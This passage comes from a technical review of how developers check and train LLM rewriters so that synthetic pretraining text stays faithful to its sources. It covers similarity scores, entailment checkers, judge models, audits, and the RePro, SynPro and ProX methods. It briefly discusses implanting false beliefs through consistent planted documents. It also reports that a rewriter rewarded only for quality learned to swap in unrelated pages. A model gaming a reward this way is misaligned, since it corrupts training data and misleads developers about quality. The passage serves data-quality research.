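Researchers who plant a falsehood repeat it many times, in documents that all agree and leave out the truth. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work that implanted beliefs with as few as 5 million tokens, which is still 10,000 pages of 500 tokens each. A rewriting error usually appears on one page, and other errors don't support it. Suppose a developer has the sleep passage rewritten ten times from the original, and each version has a 5 per cent chance of misstating how many people on the drug slept longer. On average, 0.5 versions will be wrong and 9.5 will be right. If the original stays in the mixture, it adds another correct copy. Under those conditions, a single wrong number will probably have little effect.

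Errors that a rewriter repeats are much closer to planted falsehoods. If it turns "may help" into "helps" across a whole corpus, or includes the same misconception on every page about a subject, the training text is consistent in the way the planted documents are. In *Story Imprinting*, a pattern in 1.7 per cent of the stories was enough to change behaviour, and Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty in a much larger share of sentences. The comparison is loose, because rewritten text in pretraining is usually mixed with much other text. Even so, a developer should look for repeated errors before isolated ones. A judge model that scores one document at a time can find each instance without showing that they share a pattern.

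Models are also vulnerable to errors about rare subjects. When a source is the only page about a small trial, nothing else in the corpus contradicts a mistake in its rewrite. Rewriting the page ten times can make the problem worse, because a rewriter that takes a wrong detail from its own memory may add it to every version.

None of these experiments trained a model on the ordinary, scattered errors of a rewriting pipeline. A direct test would make two rewritten versions of the same documents, one with the errors left in and one with them corrected, train a model on each, and test both models on the facts that the rewriter had distorted. Studies of more faithful rewriters compare average benchmark scores, which is a weaker test because a benchmark may contain no questions about those facts.

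## Checking the output against its source

A developer has to compare each output with its source document to count or remove a rewriter's errors. The fastest checks take a program a fraction of a second per passage, and the slowest take a person several minutes. People can't check a billion passages by hand, so it matters which errors the fast checks miss. When annotated text meets the exact-copy condition, only its notes need checking.

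### Matching names, numbers and dates

A program can list every name, number and date in the output and search for each one in the source. Numbers and dates are among the details that models most often get wrong, according to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026).

The search wrongly flags numbers that were correctly calculated from the source. For example, "45 per cent of the adults on the drug slept longer" follows from the sleep passage, but the number 45 isn't in it. The program could also accept sums, differences and ratios of the source's numbers, but then a wrong number would match by chance more often. The passage has seven numbers (2014, 120, 6, 54, 42, 118 and 2), which make 21 pairs. Accepting a sum, a difference and two ratios for each pair would add as many as 84 values.

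The search also accepts a number from the source that is applied to the wrong group, such as "118 adults took the drug". *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which traces the numbers in papers by AI research agents back to their records, addresses this by comparing the words around each number with the words around its possible origin. In the sleep passage, 118 appears next to "placebo", so a sentence about the drug group would match the passage poorly.

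Neither version of the search catches vague wording such as "More than half of them slept longer", which contains no digits to look up. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) warns that a check limited to surface errors could understate the true error rate by a factor of ten. Searching the output for the source's numbers helps here, because 54 appears in the sleep passage but not in the story about Maya and Tom. This reverse search will also flag many harmless summaries, since a summary is supposed to drop some numbers.

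Strict rules reject a lot of text. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) applied four rules, covering record identifiers, names, numbers and the type of claim, to explanations that models wrote from structured records. The rules rejected 80.3 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, though Gupta notes that these are rejection rates, not error rates. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a checker that combines the answers of three models and then compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. In its test, the number rule rejected 136 claims, 107 of which the source supported. Number matching is therefore better for flagging passages for review than for rejecting them.

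### Similarity scores

A similarity score measures how close two texts are in meaning. The best known is BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed for comparing a machine translation or image caption with one written by a person. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the words around it. The method then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. If the source has m tokens x₁ … x_m and the output has n tokens y₁ … y_n, then

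R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. R falls when the output leaves out material from the source, and P falls when it adds material. The score gives proper credit for paraphrase, so "consumers prefer imported cars" comes out close to "people like foreign cars".

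BERTScore gives a wrong number almost as much credit as the right one. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *FinNuE* that "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" scored 0.97 against the same sentence with 20%. In another example, "increased by 4%" scored 0.964 against "3.56%" and 0.976 against "40%", although 40 is ten times as large. They attribute this to the tokeniser, which splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", and to the pairing step, which matches 4 with 40 because they look alike. Across 19,578 sentence pairs, BERTScore did well at ranking small and large changes to the same sentence. When the changes were in different sentences and followed rules such as shifting a date, it ranked them correctly only 48 per cent of the time, close to chance. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers"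 even raised the score slightly.

Longer passages make the problem worse, because the score is an average over tokens. Suppose a rewrite copies a 60-token passage but changes 54 to 64, and the new number has a similarity of 0.7 to its best match. The score falls from 1 to 0.995. SynPro accepts a rephrased text with a BERTScore of 0.65, so Yu and Xiong have to combine the score with other tests. Similarity scores still take little compute and can be used to discard outputs that are on the wrong subject or leave out most of the page.

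### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. These outcomes correspond to supported, contradicted and added claims. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the early consistency checkers FactCC and SummaC improved on similarity scores by testing for inconsistency or entailment directly.

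A common way to score a whole output is

S = minⱼ max_d P(d entails rⱼ)

where the rⱼ are the sentences of the output and the d are pieces of the source. For each sentence, the formula takes the piece that supports it best, and then it keeps the result for the worst sentence, so good sentences can't hide a bad one. But the model compares a sentence with one piece at a time. "The two groups together had 238 people" needs the 120 from one sentence of the sleep passage and the 118 from the next, so it would fail if each piece were a single sentence.

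Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested several methods on answers from ChatGPT, some faithful and some with subtle errors. All except the judge model had thresholds set to catch about 95 per cent of the errors:

| Method | Errors caught (%) | Faithful answers wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large) | 94.9 | 100 |
| Two entailment models combined | 93.2 | 57 |
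| GPT-4o-mini as judge model | 67.0 | 7 |

Even with the threshold relaxed so far that it caught only 67 per cent of errors, embedding similarity still flagged about 78 per cent of faithful answers. It did separate faithful answers from errors perfectly when Sinha made the errors by swapping in the answers to other questions, so testing a checker on crude planted errors can give a badly misleading result. The entailment models in this study were general ones, and newer models trained specifically to compare claims with documents do better.

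### Splitting the output into claims

A single verdict on a whole text lets correct sentences hide an isolated error, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out. Even one sentence can be a mixture. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted 4.4 separate facts in an average ChatGPT sentence and found that 40 per cent of the sentences combined supported and unsupported ones. They therefore split a text into short statements with one piece of information each, and calculate

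f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[the source supports a]

where A is the list of statements in the text y, |A| is their number, and 1[…] equals 1 if the source supports the statement a and 0 if it doesn't. This is the faithfulness score. Min and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia, and a developer who checks rewritten text uses the source document instead.

Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites research in which aggressive splitting stripped away context and added noise. A reader can't check "Two stopped" without knowing who stopped what. If a checker divides "Two stopped because of headaches" into "two people stopped" and "they had headaches", it will also accept a rewrite in which the headaches came from stopping the drug. The procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) is meant to prevent both problems.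 A model selects the checkable sentences, rewrites each to stand alone, identifies the relationships within it, and only then splits it.

When a model rewrites a claim so that it stands alone, it may also correct the claim without being asked. HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment*, copies claims word for word for this reason. A compromise is to test the copied claim together with the sentence before it.

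### Scoring the sleep story

The story about Maya and Tom made ten factual statements, six of them supported. Checking in the other direction starts from the eight claims of the source:

| Claim in the source | In the story |
|---|---|
| The trial took place in 2014 | Kept |
| A hospital in Leeds ran it | Kept |
| The treatment was a new sleep drug | Kept |
| 120 adults received the drug | Kept |
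| After six weeks, 54 of them slept longer | Contradicted ("more than half") |
| On the placebo, 42 of 118 slept longer | Kept |
| Two people stopped because of headaches | Kept |
| The researchers said the trial was too small | Omitted |

The two scores are

faithfulness = supported statements / all factual statements in the story = 6/10 = 0.60

coverage = source claims kept correctly / all source claims = 6/8 = 0.75

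Either score alone can be perfect for a bad rewrite. If Maya said only that a hospital in Leeds tested a new sleep drug in 2014, faithfulness would be 1.00 but coverage would be 3/8, or 0.38. If she repeated the whole passage and added ten invented claims, coverage would be 1.00 but faithfulness would be 8/18, or 0.44. Repetition also distorts the faithfulness score. If Maya mentioned the year twice more and the checker counted each mention, the score would rise to 8/12, or 0.67. A checker should therefore merge duplicates before scoring.

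These scores leave out the story frame. Counting it would add about seven statements: the ward was quiet, Maya passed Tom the tea, he had slept badly, he asked a question, he drank the tea, he watched the sky, and he looked forward to bed. The source supports none of them, so faithfulness would drop to 6/17, or 0.35. Even an error-free story with all eight source claims and the same frame would score only 8/15, or 0.53. A filter that counted the frame would therefore mainly select dull stories with few such details.

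*DecMetrics* (2025) argues that treating examples and hypothetical cases as checkable penalises a writer unfairly. Min and colleagues had annotators mark some statements "irrelevant" and leave them out of the score. For conversations, *RankJudge* (2026) provides a prompt that tells the judge model to extract numbers, names, mechanisms, causes and attributions and to ignore filler such as "good question". The prompt also excludes remarks that assess another statement, such as "it is inaccurate to claim", which would help when Maya corrects something Tom has heard. But it excludes most negative claims too, on the ground that a judge can't verify an absence. "Nobody on the placebo had headaches" would go unchecked, although the sleep passage doesn't support it.

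A better rule for stories is to choose which statements to check by their subject. The developer lists what the source is about (here the trial, the hospital, the drug, the patients and the researchers), and the checker tests every statement about these things, whoever makes it. It ignores statements that are only about the invented characters, Maya and Tom, and their surroundings. Skipping every sentence that mentions an invented character would be simpler, but the checker would then miss errors such as "night workers like us", which is both a remark about Maya and Tom and a false claim about the patients.

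### Asking questions of both texts

Another method turns claims into questions, puts each question to both texts and compares the answers. QAFactEval, a checker from 2022, used question answering in this way. The sleep story and its source give these results:

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the story | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people on the drug slept longer? | 54 of 120 | More than half | Contradicted |
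| How does the drug act? | None | On melatonin | Added |
| Was the trial large enough to show an effect? | No | None | Omitted |

Questions written from the output reveal additions, and questions written from the source reveal omissions. Comparing the answers from the two texts can detect that "54 of 120" and "more than half" disagree, which a search for matching words can't. This takes more computation than a word search, since eight questions from the source and ten from the story, each answered from both texts, require 36 answers for one short passage.

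The method misses any error that no question covers. "Who took part in the trial?" would catch the error about the night workers, but "How many adults took part?" would not. A vague question can also have the same answer in texts that differ. For example, the answer to "Did anyone sleep longer on the drug?" is yes for both texts.

### Judge models

A judge model can read the source and the output together and follow paraphrase, arithmetic and implication. A single score from 1 to 5 for a whole turn of conversation, which Dutta and colleagues used for podcasts, doesn't show which claim failed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that a judge improves substantially when its prompt includes examples of errors that people have marked.

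Untrained judges can have unhelpful preferences. When Tan and colleagues compared possible continuations of a text, their judge at first favoured those that felt more complete over those that fitted the text better. Training reduced the problem. A judge with this preference might give the sleep story extra credit for its invented "bigger trial".

Omissions are especially hard for judges to detect. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested three models on chains of reasoning from which the researchers had deleted steps. All three gave inflated scores, and when only a few steps were missing, DeepSeek-V3.1's scores barely correlated with how much was missing. That model also detected the most planted errors, partly because it wrongly flagged 29.6 per cent of the intact chains. An overall coverage score is therefore a poor way to find a missing caution. It's safer to list the source's claims and have the judge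 look for each one in the output.

The standard test for checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have marked whether a document supports a claim. Its test set has 29,320 claims. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) writes as

BAcc = ½ × [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)]

TP and FN are the supported claims that the checker accepts and rejects, and TN and FP are the unsupported claims that it rejects and accepts. Since 78 per cent of the claims are supported, a checker that accepted everything would have an ordinary accuracy of 78 per cent, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent. These were the leaders in mid-November 2026, with MiniCheck-7B's 2025 result for comparison:

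| Checker | Average of 11 datasets | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | Wikipedia citations (WiCE) | Expert questions (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 81.9 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 87.1 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 82.7 | 60.2 |
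| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 65.5 | 83.0 | 59.2 |

Every leader except GauntletScore is a "decision model", which answers a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. The top scores are only about two points above MiniCheck's, and the 95 per cent interval for GauntletScore's average is 78.5 to 80.5, so the order of the leaders means little. All the leaders score close to chance on ExpertQA. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore and keep its code closed, though they have published its answer to every claim.

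Checkers with similar average scores can differ in ways that matter more to a developer. GauntletScore keeps 81.9 per cent of supported claims and catches 77.2 per cent of unsupported ones. One of its component models alone keeps 89.1 per cent and catches 66.6, yet its balanced accuracy is less than two points lower. A developer who can spare some good rewrites should prefer GauntletScore, the stricter checker. However, GauntletScore is no clear improvement on its strongest component, a general-purpose frontier model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, that model scored 79.6 and the full system scored 80.0.

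### Long sources

Checkers do worse when the source is long. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0 per cent for sources under 200 words and 77.4 per cent for those of 800 words or more. Summaries of the news articles often run to several sentences with only one wrong detail. On these articles the system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its two cheaper components caught 21 on its own. Much of that gain came from checking the summary one sentence at a time. On a sample of the articles, the frontier model nearly matched the whole system, with a balanced accuracy of 75.0 per cent against 77.1.

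*Verify with Caution* (2025) notes that some checkers have to cut a long document into pieces, which are about 500 tokens long for one MiniCheck model. A claim that draws on two distant pages then looks like one the rewrite added, because neither piece supports it alone.

In most rewriting pipelines, the rewriter works on passages of around 300 tokens. The developer can store each passage with its output, along with any earlier context the rewriter received, and check the output against exactly that text. A podcast script based on a 50-page report has a much longer source. The developer can use a search program to find the few passages most relevant to each claim in the script, but search errors will then cause errors in the check.

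### Judges that share the rewriter's blind spots

A judge often resembles the rewriter because developers train both on much the same web text. If a rewriter names the sleep drug as suvorexant from memory, a judge that has memorized the same name may accept it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Models acting as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and ordinary language models also made many of the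 same errors when grading, so using a different type of judge does not guarantee independent errors.

*C2-Faith* found that its three judges missed mostly different errors, and it suggests that together they could catch more than 98 per cent. But the researchers had planted these errors in reasoning chains. Errors that a rewriter makes naturally are more likely to seem plausible to every judge.

A second judge helps less the more its misses overlap with the first judge's. If two judges each miss 20 per cent of bad passages and their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent get past both. If they miss the same passages, the second judge catches nothing extra. Rejecting whatever either judge flags also discards more good passages. If each judge wrongly flags 10 per cent of them independently, 19 per cent are lost.

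Making the judge show its evidence reduces its reliance on memory. In *InFi-Check* (2026), models first locate the source sentences behind each claim, and then three models vote on whether those sentences are enough to support it. A program can confirm that the quoted sentences occur in the source. A judge that accepts "suvorexant" would have no source sentence to quote. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues planted known failures in model-written training data and found that stronger judges filtered better when given the exact source text. They also found that a filter for unsupported claims and a filter for general quality rejected largely different samples, so a quality score can't replace a faithfulness check.

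### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has one million rewritten passages, of which 5 per cent are bad, and a checker that catches 80 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the good ones:

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40,000 | 95,000 | 135,000 |
| Kept | 10,000 | 855,000 | 865,000 |
| All | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter cuts the share of bad passages from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent (10,000 of the 865,000 that remain). Good passages make up 70 per cent of what it flags, because they far outnumbered bad ones before filtering.

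A higher starting error rate leaves many more errors after filtering. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies put unsupported content in 6.5 to 19.2 per cent of their summaries in October 2026. If 15 per cent of the passages were bad, the same filter would keep 795,000 passages, of which 30,000, or 3.8 per cent, would be bad.

The calculation assumes that the 10 per cent false alarm rate applies to whole passages. If it applied to each claim, and the developer rejected any passage with a flagged claim, a perfect passage with ten claims would have a 65 per cent chance of rejection (1 − 0.9^10). Keeping the rate for passages at 10 per cent would require a checker that wrongly flags only about 1 per cent of claims, which is far better than the leading checkers do on LLM-AggreFact. Rejecting on a single flag would also remove the passages with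 the most facts. A developer can instead reject only when a second check confirms the flag, or when the checker is very confident.

Filters do better when the errors are easy to define. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted 264 citations from 50 court judgments, and human annotators found that 31 of the citations didn't appear in the text. An automatic filter removed 29 of those 31, along with 7 correct citations, and the error rate fell from 11.7 to 0.9 per cent. Of the 31 errors, 20 were among the 29 citations of legal principles, so an overall error rate would have hidden that most citations of that type were wrong.

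### Human audit

People are too slow to check everything, but they can estimate how many errors the automatic checks have missed. The developer draws passages at random from the text that passed the filter and has someone compare each one with its source. If a share p of the passages is bad, the chance of finding no bad ones in a sample of 300 is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

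p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a random sample of 300 passages contains no bad ones, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of all the passages are bad. For a clean sample of n passages, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean passages.

The filtered corpus in the example, in which 1.2 per cent of passages are bad, would pass this audit only 3 per cent of the time. On average, the reader would find three or four bad passages in 300. If the reader found three, the developer could conclude only that the rate of bad passages is probably below about 2.6 per cent.

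The limit covers only errors that the reader notices. If readers miss a fifth of them, a sample with no detected errors bounds the true rate at about 1.25 per cent, not 1. Min and colleagues had two people label the same claims in a tenth of their biographies, and the pairs agreed on 88 to 96 per cent of the claims, depending on which model had written the text. The team also re-examined 30 claims labelled unsupported and found that 10 per cent had been mislabelled. They paid about $4 per biography of 110 to 155 words, so auditing 300 passages at that price would cost $1,200. Checking a passage against one short source should be quicker than checking a biography against Wikipedia.

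A corpus with several formats needs a separate random sample from each. If stories make up 2 per cent of the passages, a single sample of 300 will contain about six of them, and finding no errors in those six shows almost nothing about stories in general. A further sample, from the passages that the filter rejected, shows how much good text the filter is losing and of what kind.

### Whether to reject, repair or regenerate

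The simplest response to a rewritten page that fails a check is to reject it. Rejection loses less here than in most uses of language models because the developer can put the original page in the corpus instead. However, rejection biases the rewritten part of the corpus towards passages that are easy to check, which tend to have fewer numbers and names.

Repairing flagged claims keeps more of the text than deleting them. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three ways of handling the 3,014 claims that a verifier had flagged among 7,926. Deleting them all kept 62.0 per cent of the 7,926 claims. Replacing flagged claims with wording from the source, where suitable wording existed, kept 71.6 per cent. Having a model rewrite each flagged claim, and falling back on the source's wording if the rewrite failed a second check, kept 79.3 per cent,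 but still dropped more than half of the flagged claims.

Deleting a sentence from a story can damage the text around it. In the sleep story, the scene still works if Maya no longer mentions a bigger trial, but if she no longer says how many people slept longer on the drug, Tom's question goes unanswered. Replacement works better there, because "54 of them slept longer" fits in place of "more than half".

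Repeated repair improves the output little. In Gupta's tests, the first repair raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's claims that passed the rules from 52.1 to 54.3 per cent, and the second gave no clear gain. The number of passing claims per explanation fell by 0.47, so the share rose partly because the model wrote less. A developer should therefore measure coverage again after every repair.

Regenerating the whole passage repeatedly can also let errors through. Suppose a difficult source leads the rewriter to make an error every time, and the checker misses 20 per cent of such errors. After five independent attempts, the chance that a bad version has passed is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent. Allowing only one or two attempts before reverting to the original page reduces this risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that diagnosing why a sample had failed and using the diagnosis to regenerate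 it recovered more samples than simply trying again, and caught more of the planted failures.

In one set of experiments, the size of the model that wrote the samples affected the quality of the fine-tuned model more than filtering or recovery did. This is a reason to choose a good rewriter before building an elaborate filter, though a measure of overall quality may not reflect a few factual errors.

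## Training and restricting the rewriter so that it stays faithful

A filter acts only after the rewriter has made a mistake. Developers can prevent some mistakes by training the rewriter to stay close to its source or by limiting the changes it can make.

### Why instructions are not enough

The simplest precaution is a prompt that forbids additions. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RefineX*, tested how well a strong model follows such a prompt. They told Qwen2.5-72B to clean web pages only by deleting text such as advertisements and stray links, then counted the words in its output that didn't occur in the original page. They found between 5.5 and 19.3 new words per 1,000 tokens, depending on the quality of the page. Some of these were probably corrected spellings, which the prompt didn't allow either.

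Yu and Xiong had the same problem with rephrasing. They instructed the rewriter, Qwen3-4B, not to add "explanations, notes, assumptions, or claims not found in the original text", but about a third of its rewrites still had a BERTScore below 0.65 against their sources.

They then tried to improve on the prompt, and judged each attempt by training a new 400-million-parameter model on equal parts of good original pages and rewrites. They averaged its scores on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on original text alone gave 0.189. Rewrites made with the plain prompt gave 0.198, and a longer prompt with explicit requirements for meaning, layout and length gave 0.199. Fine-tuning the rewriter on 50,000 examples by GPT-4o gave 0.192 with the plain prompt and 0.203 with the longer one. Reinforcement learning gave 0.217.

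### RePro's four rewards

For reinforcement learning, Yu and Xiong used 41,000 web pages and had the rewriter produce eight versions of each. A program scored each version, subtracted the average score of the eight and divided by their standard deviation. Training then made versions that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable, while a small penalty limited how much the rewriter changed from the starting model.

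The score of a rewrite x′ of a source document x is

r = 3 × [Q(x′) − Q(x)] + 1[BERTScore(x, x′) ≥ 0.65] + 1[same structure] + 1[length(x′) ≤ 1.25 × length(x)]

Q is a quality score from 1 to 5 given by DataMan, a model that rates text on 13 criteria, such as coherence and focus. The other three terms are the faithfulness rewards, each worth 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A language model judges structure by comparing only the layout, for example whether a bulleted list is still a bulleted list. The length limit discourages the rewriter from padding a short page with its own knowledge. The quality reward is necessary because a rewriter trained with only the faithfulness rewards could earn the maximum reward by copying the page.

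With these weights, one extra point of quality is worth as much as all the faithfulness rewards together, so an unfaithful rewrite can score as well as a faithful one. Suppose a page has a quality score of 3. A rewrite that raises it to 4 and meets all three conditions earns 3 for quality and 3 for faithfulness, or 6 in total. A free essay on the same subject that reaches 5 and fails every condition also earns 6.

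None of the rewards compares individual claims. If the rewriter changed "54 of them slept longer" to "64 of them slept longer" in the sleep passage, the layout and length would stay the same and BERTScore would fall only slightly. The trained rewriter still preserved 95 per cent of its sources' key points, so these indirect signals discourage much distortion. They are weakest against small changes of wording, such as writing "casualties" for deaths.

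### What happens when only quality counts

When Yu and Xiong removed the faithfulness rewards, the quality score quickly rose to a high level and the three other measures fell sharply. The rewriter had learned to replace weak pages with different ones, because that was the easiest way to raise the score. The Gallipoli text with the wrong starting date came from this version of the rewriter.

Average BERTScore was 0.75 with all four rewards, 0.69 with prompting alone and 0.56 when the BERTScore reward was removed. Removing the structure reward made the rewriter put too many pages into Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists, while prompting alone tended to turn Markdown into plain text. Removing the length reward made the rewrites much longer. Quality still improved greatly with all four rewards, as the share of pages with the top quality score rose from 20 to 60 per cent, compared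 with 25 per cent for prompting alone.

The choice of quality measure also matters. When rewarded for the word-sequence classifier's score instead, the rewriter produced the academic-sounding Gallipoli text that left out the death tolls. Another reward estimated how much each text would help a model in training, and in this experiment the rewriter stopped rewriting altogether. Yu and Xiong conclude that a good measure for selecting pages may be a poor one for training a rewriter. Changing the weight on DataMan's score from 3 to 1 or 6 made less difference, although the higher weight made the faithfulness rewards fluctuate more.

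### Whether faithfulness improves the trained model

The main evidence that it does comes from the same 400-million-parameter set-up:

| Training text | All 22 tests | Commonsense | Reading | Symbolic problems | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages only | 0.189 | 0.270 | 0.056 | 0.150 | 0.177 |
| With rewrites, no faithfulness rewards | 0.195 | 0.224 | 0.068 | 0.170 | 0.204 |
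| With rewrites, all rewards | 0.217 | 0.285 | 0.072 | 0.194 | 0.212 |
| With questions and answers, no faithfulness constraint | 0.208 | 0.241 | 0.112 | 0.157 | 0.230 |

The faithfulness rewards account for about 80 per cent of the gain over original pages (0.022 of 0.028). The gain is far larger than the chance variation between samples of original pages (standard deviation 0.00025 across three runs), but Yu and Xiong couldn't afford to repeat the rewriting, so they don't know how much its results vary.

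In the last row, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much stronger rewriter, turned pages into questions and answers with no faithfulness constraint. The model trained on the result did clearly better on reading and world knowledge, and achieved about two-thirds of RePro's overall gain. Part of this gain probably comes from the rewriter's own knowledge and part from the format, since several of the tests consist of questions. The questions came only from pages that had passed the quality filter, while RePro also rewrote pages that had failed it. The comparison therefore shows that unconstrained text can be useful, but not how well a faithful question-and-answer set from the same pages would have done.

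The gain from RePro also shrinks in larger models. Its best version beat the originals by 14.5 per cent at 400 million parameters, 4.7 per cent at 1.4 billion and 3.7 per cent at 2.8 billion. At 1.4 billion, ReWire's 70-billion-parameter rewriter, which adds outside facts freely, scored slightly higher than RePro on world knowledge (0.312 against 0.303). Forbidding such additions seems to lower scores slightly on tests of this kind.

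The faithfulness rewards measure closeness to the source in meaning, layout and length. Removing them makes the text less accurate, but also longer and more uniform, and the added length or uniformity could also hurt the trained model. The 0.022 is therefore good evidence for staying close to the source, but weaker evidence that false claims themselves lower benchmark scores.

### SynPro's rewards for questions and answers

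RePro's conditions suit rephrasing but not reformatting. A question-and-answer set has a different layout from its source and shares fewer words with it, so the structure and BERTScore rewards would give even a correct one a low score. In SynPro, Yu and Xiong therefore use a small judge model to give reformatted text a reward of 1 or 0. They also used this model to measure SynPro's error rate, and it was right on 95 per cent of its validation examples. For rephrased text, they keep RePro's three conditions but multiply them, so a text that fails any one of them gets no reward.

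SynPro is meant for a developer who has run out of text, so a further reward favours material that the model in training hasn't yet learned. The method starts from a copy of that model and trains it on a reference set, FLAN, which is a collection of language tasks. The reward for a rewrite x′ is the resulting fall in its loss:

influence = loss of x′ before training on FLAN − loss of x′ after training on FLAN

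The calculation measures how much training on FLAN helps with x′, although the question of interest is how much training on x′ would help with FLAN. For one small training step the two are approximately equal, since both depend on how closely the parameter changes that improve the model on x′ match those that improve it on FLAN. Measuring the effect of FLAN on x′ takes far less compute, because the model trains on FLAN only once and each rewrite needs only two evaluations, one before that training and one after.

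The total score is the quality score plus the faithfulness reward plus three times the influence. Influence averaged about 0.3 in the finished system, so after weighting it adds nearly as much to the total as faithfulness does.

SynPro works in rounds. The model trains on the originals and a first set of rewrites until its loss on FLAN stops improving. The developers then retrain the rewriter with the current model's influence scores, have it rewrite the originals again, and add the new text to the old. Every rewrite is therefore made from an original rather than from an earlier rewrite. Three rounds were enough, and over them the share of factual questions among the reformatted text rose from 45.3 to 54.1 per cent, which suggests that the reward steered the rewriter towards facts the model still lacked.

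Yu and Xiong gave each model about a tenth of the text it would ideally have and compared average accuracy on nine tests:

| Model size and original text | Originals repeated (%) | RePro (%) | SynPro (%) | Unlimited original text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters, 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| 1.1 billion parameters, 2.2 billion tokens | 51.7 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
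| 2 billion parameters, 4 billion tokens | 54.5 | Not tested | 58.6 | 57.8 |

The last column is for models that read as many tokens as SynPro's but never saw the same text twice. On average, rewriting a small collection worked about as well as having 17 to 60 times as much original text, but the results differed between tests. At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro's model scored 45.9 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, against 40.6 for the model trained on unrepeated text. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, SynPro's model scored 49.2 against 52.6. Training on questions and answers, with a reward tied to a set of language tasks, probably helps most on tests with a similar form. SynPro also did better than repetition on ordinary text, with a loss of 3.242 on a sample from C4 against 3.359.

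Much of SynPro's improvement depended on training the rewriter. In the smallest set-up, the same two kinds of rewriting with prompts alone gave a benchmark average of 48.5 per cent. Training without the faithfulness reward also gave 48.5 per cent, compared with 49.1 without the influence reward and 47.9 without the quality reward. Removing the faithfulness reward lowered the average by 1.8 points, about half of SynPro's lead over repetition. More than 40 per cent of that loss came from CommonsenseQA, while accuracy on two science tests, ARC-Easy and SciQ, rose very slightly. Rewarding faithfulness can evidently raise a benchmark average even when scores on tests of factual knowledge hardly change.

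The improvement doesn't rely much on knowledge from an outside model. When Yu and Xiong built the rewriter from a 400-million-parameter model they had trained only on the same small collection and FLAN, the result was 49.8 per cent, half a point below the standard version. Roberts and colleagues found something similar with their own rewriters.

### Allowing only edits

A stricter approach is to have the model write editing instructions instead of the new text. In ProX, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Programming Every Example*, a small model reads each page and writes a short program, which ordinary software then applies to the stored text. The model can keep or drop a whole page. Within a page, it can remove a range of lines, replace one string with another, or leave the passage unchanged. The team had Llama 3 models write such programs for sample pages, then fine-tuned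 models of 350 million to 1.7 billion parameters on those programs.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 750-million-parameter model on about 26 billion tokens of web text. Its average accuracy on ten tests was 42.1 per cent with the raw text, 43.5 after ProX had dropped whole pages, and 44.6 after it had also edited the remaining pages. Much of the gain comes from discarding text, since only 23 to 29 per cent of the original tokens survived. This is a drawback for a developer who is short of text.

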